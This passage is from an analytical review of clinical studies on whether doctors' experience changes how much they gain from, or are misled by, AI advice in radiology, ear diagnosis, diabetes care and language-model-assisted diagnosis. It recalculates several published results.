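*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) describes a study of 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments: 119 general practitioners, 59 trainees in emergency medicine and 53 specialists. The doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays, ten of which showed a pneumothorax. Five of those ten were subtle. The doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then saw the AI's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan, which gives a definite answer. The AI was right about every X-ray.

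The share of cases in which general practitioners wanted a scan rose by 22 percentage points after they saw the AI's output, compared with 17 for specialists and 13 for trainees. This may not mean that the least familiar doctors gained most, because the general practitioners' requests rose as much for large pneumothoraces, which doctors nearly always spotted without help, as for subtle ones. In the subtle cases, requests rose by 36 points among general practitioners and 43 among specialists.

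Cırıl and colleagues also measured how many subtle pneumothoraces the doctors caught, and found a rise of about 30 points in every group. They counted a case as caught if the doctor identified it at first or ordered a scan after seeing the AI's output. A doctor who was unsure at first and already wanted a scan therefore counted as missing the case before the AI's help and catching it afterwards. This overstates the effect of the AI. The published counts allow a fairer comparison, in which wanting a scan counts as a catch both times:

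| Subtle pneumothoraces caught | Before AI | After AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 67.1% | 79.7% | 12.6 points |
| Emergency medicine trainees | 73.9% | 89.5% | 15.6 points |
| Emergency medicine specialists | 75.1% | 92.1% | 17.0 points |

On this count, the specialists improved most. The general practitioners had missed more cases but recovered only about 38 percent of them, compared with about 68 percent for the specialists. The argument that less familiar people gain most depends on everyone accepting good advice about equally often. In these subtle cases, the specialists were more likely to act on a correct alert, which more than made up for having fewer mistakes to correct.

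The differences are small, and the survey had no option for a doctor who decided to order a scan because of the AI. Thirty percent of the pairs of answers were logically inconsistent. Some doctors may also have dropped a scan because the alert convinced them that there was a pneumothorax, and the table counts those cases as missed. The expected advantage for the least familiar doctors did not appear in this large sample, but the study doesn't show that specialists gain more in general.

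### Why specialists may gain less

The simplest explanation is that specialists have fewer mistakes to correct. In the skin lesion experiment, the AI's advice removed 25 percent of the non-experts' diagnostic errors and 22 percent of the dermatologists'. The non-experts gained more percentage points of accuracy because they started with more errors. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect also hid part of the benefit to radiologists, who were right 94.6 percent of the time with arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows helped radiologists substantially too.

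Another possible explanation is that specialists give the advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. Measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average.

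The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their estimates moved towards it, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much weight they gave to each source of information, where 1 is the weight that a perfect reasoner would give. Radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. In terms of odds, the model is:

odds after advice = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

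Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a patient has fluid in the lungs, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an estimate that is 16 times as likely for a patient who has the condition as for one who doesn't. At full weight, this evidence would raise the odds to 16 to 4, a probability of 80 percent. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues found, the radiologist ends up at about 38 percent and may well still decide the patient is healthy.

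With this mistake alone, the AI's advice would still help, just less than it could. But the radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect a condition and also raises the AI's estimate, the radiologist may count the shadow twice, which can make the decision worse than it would have been without advice. Accuracy fell when the AI's estimate was uncertain and rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

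The advice also helped radiologists when they had been unsure, and harmed them when they had been confident that the condition was absent. This fits the view that the least familiar users gain most, if less familiar people are unsure more often. However, all the participants were radiologists, so the experiment can't show that specialists discount advice more than other doctors do. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a later analysis of their data, by Yu and colleagues, in which a radiologist's experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict how much the AI helped.

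Other results suggest that specialists are not especially dismissive of AI advice. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated the advice more highly than non-radiologists did, and were more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI. The Turkish specialists' requests for scans rose more than the general practitioners' did after a correct alert for a subtle pneumothorax, but less after one for a large pneumothorax. Having fewer errors to correct is therefore a better-supported explanation for specialists' smaller gains than greater distrust.

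### Doctors who treat diabetes

More than 500 million people have diabetes, and 80 percent of them live in low- and middle-income countries, where trained primary care doctors are scarce. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care*, built a system for these doctors. One part checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness. The other is a language model that writes recommendations for managing the patient's diabetes.

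To test the first part, researchers recruited six primary care doctors in Shanghai and six in rural Anhui province. At each site, two doctors had under two years of experience grading retinal images, two had about four years, and two had over six. They graded images alone, then graded the same ones a week later with the AI's help. Their average accuracy in identifying patients who needed a referral rose from 81.0 to 92.3 percent.

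In the main text, Li and colleagues give the range of results across doctors instead of the gains for each level of experience. When the Shanghai doctors graded standard photographs alone, they caught between 37.2 and 81.6 percent of the eyes that needed a referral. With AI, the range was 78.0 to 98.4 percent. The doctor who started at 37.2 percent must therefore have gained at least 40.8 percentage points, while the doctor who started at 81.6 percent can have gained at most 16.8. The doctors also raised fewer false alarms with AI, so they were not simply referring more people.

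This is good evidence that the doctors who were worst at the task gained most, but weaker evidence about familiarity, because the lowest-performing doctor was not necessarily one of the least experienced. Li and colleagues also warn that a week may have been too short for the doctors to forget the images.

Twelve primary care doctors at a clinic in China then worked without the whole system for six weeks and with it for the next six. Among patients whose retinopathy needed a specialist, 58 percent saw one within two weeks in the first period and 78 percent in the second. The patients were not randomly assigned, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The comparison also covers all the doctors' patients together, so it doesn't show whether the least experienced doctors' patients benefited most.

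Insulin dosing is another task in which less experienced doctors have more room to improve. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 15 physicians and an AI recommended doses for 40 patients, and researchers compared these with the doses an expert panel had chosen.

| Who chose the dose | Average error, in units of insulin |
|---|---|
| Physicians with 1 to 3 years of experience | 1.46 |
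| Physicians with 4 to 7 years | 1.27 |
| The AI | 1.18 |
| Physicians with 8 to 20 years | 0.95 |

Copying the AI would have reduced the junior physicians' average error by 0.28 units and increased the senior physicians' by 0.23. But the physicians did not receive the AI's advice, so the comparison can't show how much of the possible improvement they would have achieved with it.

Trials with patients have mostly tested whether these systems control blood sugar well enough. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* describes a randomised trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which AI-guided dosing was not inferior to treatment by senior endocrinology physicians. This suggests that the advice is good enough to help a junior doctor, but testing whether junior doctors gain more would require comparing junior and senior doctors who both use the system. *Clinical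 Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, compares the trials by type of system, patients, control treatment, length and blood sugar results, but not by the prescriber's experience. For insulin dosing, the claim that less familiar clinicians gain most is therefore based on their larger errors when working alone, not on a measured difference in gain.

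### Experiments in which the AI is always right

The main objection to this view is that some of its evidence comes from experiments in which the advice was never wrong. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, a physician's answer counted as correct if it agreed with the suggested diagnosis. A physician who accepted all eight diagnoses without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100 percent. The arrows may have helped the non-radiologists see the abnormalities, or they may have made them more willing to accept any advice. Both effects would produce the same scores, but only the first would be an improvement in judgement.

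The second part of the formula for gain subtracts the right answers that people abandon because of wrong advice. If the AI is never wrong, this part is always zero, and greater deference can only raise a person's score. The pneumothorax study by Cırıl and colleagues has the same limitation, which they acknowledge. Such experiments can measure how much people might gain from a perfect adviser, but not whether the people who gained most would also lose most from a faulty one.

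Gaube and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to test an ideal case, and because one bad diagnosis among only eight X-rays might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser altogether. They also say that AI would improve care only if it were highly accurate, partly because physicians in their earlier experiment often failed to reject wrong advice.

The objection applies less to the other experiments. The AI systems used by Ho, Yan and Li and their colleagues all made mistakes, so the measured improvements already account for any harm from wrong advice. The junior readers in Taiwan and the weakest graders in Shanghai still gained the most. A hospital deciding whether to buy one of these systems for its general doctors could reasonably give these results more weight than those with a perfect adviser.

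Even so, any overall improvement in accuracy depends on the mix of cases. Half of the eyes in the retinal experiment needed a referral, and 42 percent of the X-rays in Taiwan showed a pneumothorax. Few clinics see proportions that high. Where most patients are healthy, catching missed cases adds less to overall accuracy, and false alarms reduce it more. An AI that helped junior readers in the experiment could help them much less in an ordinary clinic, or make them less accurate.

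The same problem affects the plan to use AI where there are no specialists. If a rural hospital gave its emergency doctors an AI because no radiologist is on duty at night, those doctors would have to notice the AI's errors themselves.

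## The view that familiarity protects against wrong advice

To notice a mistake in an AI's advice, a person needs something to compare the advice with. Suppose an app tells Ruth and Owen that a fruit smoothie is a good breakfast for someone with type 2 diabetes. Ruth remembers that smoothies raised her husband's glucose readings, so she looks at the advice more closely. Owen has no prior view, so he starts from the recommendation, remembers that fruit is healthy, and takes that as a reason to agree.

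Some writers on medical AI expect familiarity to protect against wrong advice in clinics too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often than others do, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Familiarity would then help by making advice quicker to check. A dermatologist can compare a suggested diagnosis with hundreds of remembered patients in seconds, while a general practitioner may have to look it up. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, links catching errors to thinking for oneself first, since both lay people and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation at the start.

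*ChatGPT in Medical Education* offers another explanation. Students and junior doctors may defer to AI because they lack confidence in their own skills, whereas people with more experience of a task tend to value an algorithm's output less. But people who discount all AI advice will reject more of the good advice along with the bad, while people who check it will reject the bad and still accept the good. If familiarity works through checking, familiar people should have a higher retention rate without a lower adoption rate. An experiment must record both rates to separate the two explanations.

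### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

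| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from a press release by the journal's publisher, RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which says the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months.

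The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated an average of about 5.5 of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the inexperienced ones about 2.4. This gap of 26 percentage points is too large to be chance, even with only five people in the most experienced group (95 percent confidence interval about 13 to 38 points). But the moderately experienced radiologists did barely better than the inexperienced ones, so either the protection takes many years to develop or those five people were unusual.

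Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly the wrong suggestions biased the ratings. When the suggested category was too high, the average score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. A rating that is too high can send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests, and one that is too low can leave a cancer untreated.

The experiment does not show how well each group would have rated the 12 mammograms without the AI's advice. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 9 correctly and inexperienced ones 4, both groups kept about 60 percent of their correct answers, and the very experienced group was more accurate but no better at resisting wrong advice.

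*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes another experiment, which did record what people thought without AI. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

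| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the three groups were equally accurate on these scans, so the later differences come from how the readers responded to the advice, as the protective view predicts. But with nine readers across three levels of experience, one unusually suspicious or trusting person could have produced much of the pattern.

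*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared specialists with other doctors in a larger experiment. The researchers gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis and supporting findings, and two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. This label made no significant difference to accuracy.

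| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy on X-rays with wrong advice (calculated from the rows above) | 50% | 38% |
| Gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |

The radiologists were clearly better at rejecting wrong advice. On a seven-point scale, they also rated its quality about 1.0 point lower than that of right advice, compared with 0.4 points lower for the other physicians. Some of the X-rays on which wrong advice lowered accuracy most had an abnormality behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors are known to miss things. A doctor who doesn't know to look there may see nothing that contradicts the advice.

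Yet the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was about as wide for radiologists as for the other physicians, although radiologists were more accurate with both. Gaube and colleagues also counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one, so the scores reflect suspicion as well as knowledge. Neither years of practice nor any other personal characteristic they measured significantly predicted who would accept wrong advice in either group. The protection seems to have come with the specialty rather than with extra years in it.

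### Ear infections and the two ratios

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, collected enough data to calculate both retention and adoption rates. Otitis media is inflammation of the middle ear. Doctors often diagnose an acute infection, and prescribe antibiotics, when there isn't one. The researchers showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 general practitioners, trainees and medical students in Sweden. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected, or had fluid behind it without an acute infection.

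Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis, supposedly from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

Hedman and colleagues report an automation-bias ratio, which covers the same cases as the retention rate. It divides the right answers that participants gave up by those they kept. Across all participants this was 174 / 148 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that people gave up more right answers than they kept. The retention rate follows from it:

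retention rate = 1 / (1 + automation-bias ratio)

A second ratio, which covers the same cases as the adoption rate, divides the number of wrong answers that participants kept by the number they corrected (746 / 784, or about 0.95). The same formula converts this ratio into the adoption rate.

| | Medical students | Up to 5 years of practice | 6 to 10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
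| Automation-bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Retention rate | 42% | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| Ratio for holding on to wrong answers | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Adoption rate | 48% | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice, alone | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Accuracy on the same three with AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

Doctors with more experience accepted more of the AI's right advice and rejected more of its wrong advice, so they were not simply more stubborn. When students disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 58 percent of the time if it was wrong. The most experienced doctors switched 60 percent of the time if it was right and 47 percent if it was wrong. Unlike the students, they showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, as they should if they were checking it.

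The 11-point difference in retention could easily be chance, because it comes from so few decisions. The 73 students each saw three photographs with wrong advice and were right on their own 35 percent of the time, so they had only about 77 right answers to keep or abandon. The 34 most experienced doctors had about 57. The difference in adoption is better supported, as it comes from about 400 decisions by students and 180 by the doctors. All the results on wrong advice also depend on the same three photographs, and another three might have given different results.

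As in the meal experiment, some answers changed even when the AI gave no reason to change them. When participants answered correctly without the AI and it then agreed with them, 9 percent of their answers still became wrong on the second viewing.

Accuracy rose by a similar amount at every level of experience, with a gain of 10 points among students and 11 or 12 in the other groups. The most experienced doctors had fewer mistakes to correct, but they corrected a larger share of them. Cırıl and colleagues instead expect junior doctors to benefit most from right advice and to be harmed most by wrong advice. They draw on the Taiwanese X-ray experiment for the benefit and on the mammography experiment for the harm.

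### How much protection experience gives

The most experienced doctors gave up 9 right answers for every 10 they kept, a ratio of 0.9, and their accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56 to 36 percent. This ratio doesn't support Hedman and colleagues' claim that the AI's mistakes did not mislead these doctors. The students' accuracy fell from 35 to 17 percent, a slightly smaller drop in percentage points.

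The doctors still finished with more than twice the students' accuracy. Most of that lead came from knowing more answers at the start. If the doctors had kept right answers only as often as the students did, they would have finished at about 30 percent instead of 36. It makes no difference to a patient whether a doctor is right from knowing more or from resisting bad advice, but the hope that experienced doctors will act as a safety check on the AI depends on their resisting bad advice.

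The mammography results look worse for the view that familiarity protects against wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, a drop of nearly half. Dratsch had expected some influence, particularly on less experienced radiologists, but in the RSNA release called the effect on highly experienced ones surprising.

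The ear study suggests that a gap like this overstates the harm from wrong advice. With AI, participants were right 83 percent of the time when the advice was right and 25 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 58 points. But when working alone, they had been right 67 percent of the time on the photographs that came with right advice and 41 percent on those that came with wrong advice, so 26 points of the gap were there before they saw any advice. Right advice added 16 points and wrong advice took away 16. The 37-point gap among the very experienced radiologists probably also includes some benefit from right suggestions, and perhaps some difference in how hard the mammograms were. The loss caused by wrong suggestions was therefore probably smaller than 37 points, though nobody can calculate it without unaided ratings.

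Knowledge also can't help clinicians who don't look closely enough to use it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 percent. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they may have missed some that they would have recognised after a second look.

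*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a commentary by the same team as *Do as AI say*, also warns that advice that appears automatically may lead physicians to search for evidence that confirms it. When physicians ask a colleague for advice, they have usually reviewed the case themselves first.

These experiments were artificial. In the mammography study, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists were not treating real patients. Sánchez's (2026) review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concluded that the studies of harm do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. In all three radiology experiments and the ear study, the most familiar group did best when the advice was wrong. The size of their advantage varied, from complete protection against false aneurysms to a modest and uncertain difference for ear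 infections.

Resisting advice also causes errors when the advice is right. The ear study's participants gave up 174 right answers because of the AI's mistakes, but kept 746 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. Among the most experienced doctors, the figures were about 27 and 72. The AI was right on 18 of 21 photographs, or 86 percent. These doctors scored 80 percent by deciding for themselves when to trust it, so they would have done better by always copying it. With a less accurate AI, resisting its advice would do more good than harm.

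### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which doctors may find harder to dismiss than an AI's mark on an image.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to a version of the recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which version each had seen.

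Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Their familiarity with AI did not prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

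*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal indicated which advice to doubt, as familiarity is supposed to do.

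The abstracts of both trials show that doctors follow a language model's mistakes. They do not break down the results by clinical experience, so they do not show whether experienced doctors follow fewer of these mistakes.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* compares doctors with different levels of experience. In the study, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases, first alone and then with a language model's output. There were seven each of doctors who had just finished their residency, senior doctors in other specialties, senior doctors in haematology and consultant haematologists. Alone, the first two groups scored significantly lower than the other two. After they saw the model's suggestions, no significant differences remained between the groups.

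This fits the view that people least familiar with a domain gain most, and the lack of differences may be partly due to the small groups. The scores also combine all five cases, so they can't show whether the haematologists were better at spotting a bad suggestion. If everyone moves toward the same list of diagnoses, they will also do so when the list is wrong.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that doctors' protection depends heavily on what comes with the advice. When the model was wrong and gave no citation that supported its answer, physicians who had been right kept their answer 92 percent of the time. When it did give such a citation, they kept it only 35 percent of the time. There were 48 such decisions, and the percentages match 23 of 25 and 8 of 23. The adoption rate for correct advice rose from 34 to 77 percent with a supporting citation, so physicians became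 more deferential whether the advice was good or bad. They may have assumed that somebody had already checked the cited answer, and so skipped their own check.

### People who live with diabetes

Ruth's knowledge comes from daily practice, and patients have most of this kind of knowledge. Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune condition that requires frequent insulin injections, and managing it can take hundreds of decisions a day. *Co-designing opportunities for Human-Centred Machine Learning in supporting Type 1 diabetes decision-making* (Stawarz, Katz and colleagues, 2023) describes nine months of work with 15 people in the UK who had lived with the condition for 3 to 34 years. The researchers interviewed each person and held six workshops to design apps that would help with these decisions.

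The researchers had expected to design tools for everyday use, but the participants didn't want them. They trusted their own rules for ordinary days, such as always eating before bed after drinking alcohol. A man who had lived with diabetes for more than 30 years thought he would learn little about daily life from an app, but he would have liked help with holidays, time zones and exercise. A woman with almost as much experience thought an app could be very useful to newly diagnosed people.

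Participants also described checking advice against their own sense of what was right. One said, "If what it's telling you seems completely wrong you probably wouldn't go with it." But Stawarz and colleagues did not test whether participants could recognise wrong advice. The example app that participants tried did not use machine learning, and they had all volunteered because they were interested in diabetes technology.

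The participants wanted help most when they were ill, travelling or otherwise out of their routine. *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Integration of AI in Diabetes Care*, a review of interview studies, reports a similar wish for a safety net. An app has the least data about these situations because they are rare. One participant explained that during a long cold she raised her background insulin, the dose that works steadily through the day. The higher dose came to seem normal, and as she recovered it would push her blood sugar too low. An app that had learned from those three weeks could easily recommend the same dose. Other participants suggested labelling data from periods of illness so that the app would treat it separately.

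Familiarity may therefore protect people least when they need it most. On a first trip across several time zones, the app is more likely to be wrong than on an ordinary day because it has fewer similar days to learn from, and its user is less likely to notice because they know less about what to expect. In one scenario that participants drew, an app recommends the wrong insulin dose before a trip to the gym, and the user finds out when their blood sugar drops on the way there. The participants saw this error as part of teaching the app.

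Experience affects how people respond to devices that adjust insulin automatically. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that new users often spend several weeks comparing the system's decisions with their own glucose readings, sometimes with extra finger-prick tests. People who have managed their diabetes for many years tend to be more sceptical. Some of this scepticism is useful, since the systems make mistakes, but it can also get in the way. Users need to stop making constant small corrections while the algorithm learns, which is hard for someone who has made them for 20 years.

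Experienced people can also keep making the same mistake. One workshop participant, a nurse who had lived with diabetes for 12 years, called herself "a chronic over-corrector". When her blood sugar was low, she ate too much, then injected too much insulin to correct the resulting high, and ended up low again. She knew about the pattern and still repeated it. An app that told her to eat less and wait would have been right, but she would have had to go against a years-long habit to follow it.

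## The view that familiarity as usually recorded predicts little

Researchers who doubt the usual measures of familiarity argue that people with the same job title and years of practice respond to AI advice very differently, so a hospital that assigns an AI system by seniority may give it to people whose decisions it makes worse and withhold it from people it would help. For example, the nurse who over-corrected had lived with diabetes for 12 years, but someone else who had lived with it as long might never have picked up the habit. Advice to eat less and wait would help only the nurse.

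Pranav Rajpurkar, a senior author of the main study behind this view, says in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* that when radiologists use AI, "some are helped while others are hurt by it". He thinks the average effect alone hides this.

This view holds that years of experience, specialty and job title do not predict whose accuracy AI will improve. People who know more may still read X-rays better, both with and without AI.

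### What AI advice did to 140 radiologists

Yu and colleagues' 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* used data from 140 of the 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Of these, 107 worked for companies that read scans remotely. Each read 60 cases, half with the AI's estimates and half without. The other 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and read the same 60 cases in every condition, with two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the images.

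For each X-ray, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. The AI gave its own probabilities as advice, without explanation. Yu and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the average probability given by a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. If the panel's average was 95 and a radiologist said 70 alone and 85 with AI, the radiologist's error fell from 25 points to 10, a gain of 15.

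A radiologist's average gain over a few dozen cases is partly luck. Someone who happened to get difficult cases without the AI and easy ones with it would seem to have gained a lot. To allow for this, Yu and colleagues used a method called empirical Bayes. They first measured how much the 140 raw gains varied, then subtracted the variation that chance alone would produce, which they estimated from the standard error of each gain. What remained was their estimate of how much the true gains varied. They then moved each radiologist's gain toward the group average, and moved the noisiest ones furthest:

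adjusted gain = average gain + (true variance / (true variance + noise variance)) × (raw gain − average gain)

Suppose the average gain is 0.1 points, the true gains have a variance of 0.25, and the noise in one radiologist's result has a variance of 0.75. The adjustment then keeps 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or a quarter, of her difference from the average. If her raw gain is 2.1 points, her adjusted gain is 0.1 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.6 points.

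Large differences between radiologists remained after this adjustment. The AI's effect ranged from increasing one radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing another's by 1.4 points. These effects look small because most findings are absent from most X-rays, which keeps average errors low. Working alone, the radiologists had average errors of between 6 and 14 points. The interquartile range was about 2 points for unaided error and 0.8 points for the gain from AI, so the AI's effect varied about 40 percent as much as skill did. On the question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

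### What the radiologists' backgrounds predicted

Yu and colleagues sorted the radiologists by the gains themselves to see how well any predictor could do. The half with the larger gains improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Sorting people by any result will separate them on that result, so the 0.83-point gap shows only how large a gap a perfect predictor would produce.

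Yu and colleagues then tested whether they could predict the radiologists' gains from three facts that a hospital might know about its staff: whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. Of the 140 radiologists, 136 had given this information in a survey. Yu and colleagues fitted a model to half of them, used it to predict the gains of the other half, and then swapped the halves, so that each radiologist's gain was predicted without using their own data.

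| How the radiologists were sorted | Gain of the lower half | Gain of the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| By their actual gains | −0.36 | 0.47 |
| By the gain predicted from their background | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The radiologists whose backgrounds suggested larger gains did not gain more. None of the three background facts predicted gains on its own either. Experience with AI tools seemed to matter for one finding, fluid in the lung tissue (p = 0.009), but Yu and colleagues had tested 15 findings, and the result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

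This null result is much more informative than the one in the diabetes meal-choice experiment, but it is still imprecise. Each gain in the bottom row has a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.32 points. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the true difference between the groups could be as large as 0.4 points in either direction, which is half of what a perfect predictor would achieve. The data therefore give more support to the claim that familiarity predicts little than to the claim that it predicts nothing.

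Everyone in the study was also a radiologist, and even the least experienced had far more familiarity with chest X-rays than the junior radiographers who gained most in the Taiwanese X-ray experiment or the general practitioners in the skin studies. Yu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found links between experience and gain because their samples were smaller and less varied. That may be right for comparisons among specialists, but it is no reason to dismiss a gap between radiologists and people who seldom read X-rays, because the 140 participants included none of the latter.

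Radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much they gained from the AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on separate cases, because on the same cases a few unlucky readings would have made a radiologist look both less skilled and more helped by the AI. Radiologists with larger errors gained slightly more on average, but the relationship was not significant. The radiologists who were best without the AI were generally still best with it.

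Experience may predict little about how much radiologists gain from AI because reading X-rays and weighing a machine's estimate are different skills. In the same experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' diagnoses improved when they saw the patient's clinical history, but not, on average, when they saw the AI's probabilities. Radiologists use clinical histories every day, but more years of doing so may not teach them how much weight to give an AI's estimate.

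On that account, familiarity with AI should help where domain familiarity does not, yet it did not predict gains among the 140 radiologists. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which it mattered more. Of 259 clinicians, 78 had used a clinical decision-support tool before and 181 had not. Seeing the AI's predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among the experienced users and 12 among the newcomers, a difference small enough to be chance. When the AI withheld some of its predictions, the experienced users recovered all 9 points, but the newcomers recovered only 3. The newcomers' false-negative rate was also 13 points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points higher for the experienced users. Newcomers may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

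### Errors in the AI's estimates

The quality of the AI's advice predicted the radiologists' gains much better than their backgrounds did. Yu and colleagues grouped the assessments by how far the AI's probability was from the panel's.

| Distance between the AI and the panel | Radiologists' average gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
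| Over 80 | −16.8 |

About 82 percent of the assessments fall in the first row and fewer than 0.2 percent in the last. The good advice in the first row raised the overall average by about 0.82 × 0.68 = 0.56 points. Since the overall gain was only about 0.08 points, the bad advice in the other rows must have cancelled almost all of that increase.

Radiologists' errors grew by 2.9 points when the AI's estimate was 20 to 40 points too high, but shrank by 2.7 points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. This may be because radiologists working alone tend to overestimate the probability of disease, so even an estimate that is too low moves them in the right direction.

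Yu and colleagues did not choose which cases the AI got wrong, and they warn against reading the table as a measure of cause and effect. An X-ray that badly misleads the AI may be unusual in ways that also change how a radiologist responds to advice. But the steady fall from row to row fits the experiments in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice and the doctors followed it. The fall also shows how a person's gain can depend on luck, because two equally skilled radiologists who see different cases will receive different numbers of bad estimates.

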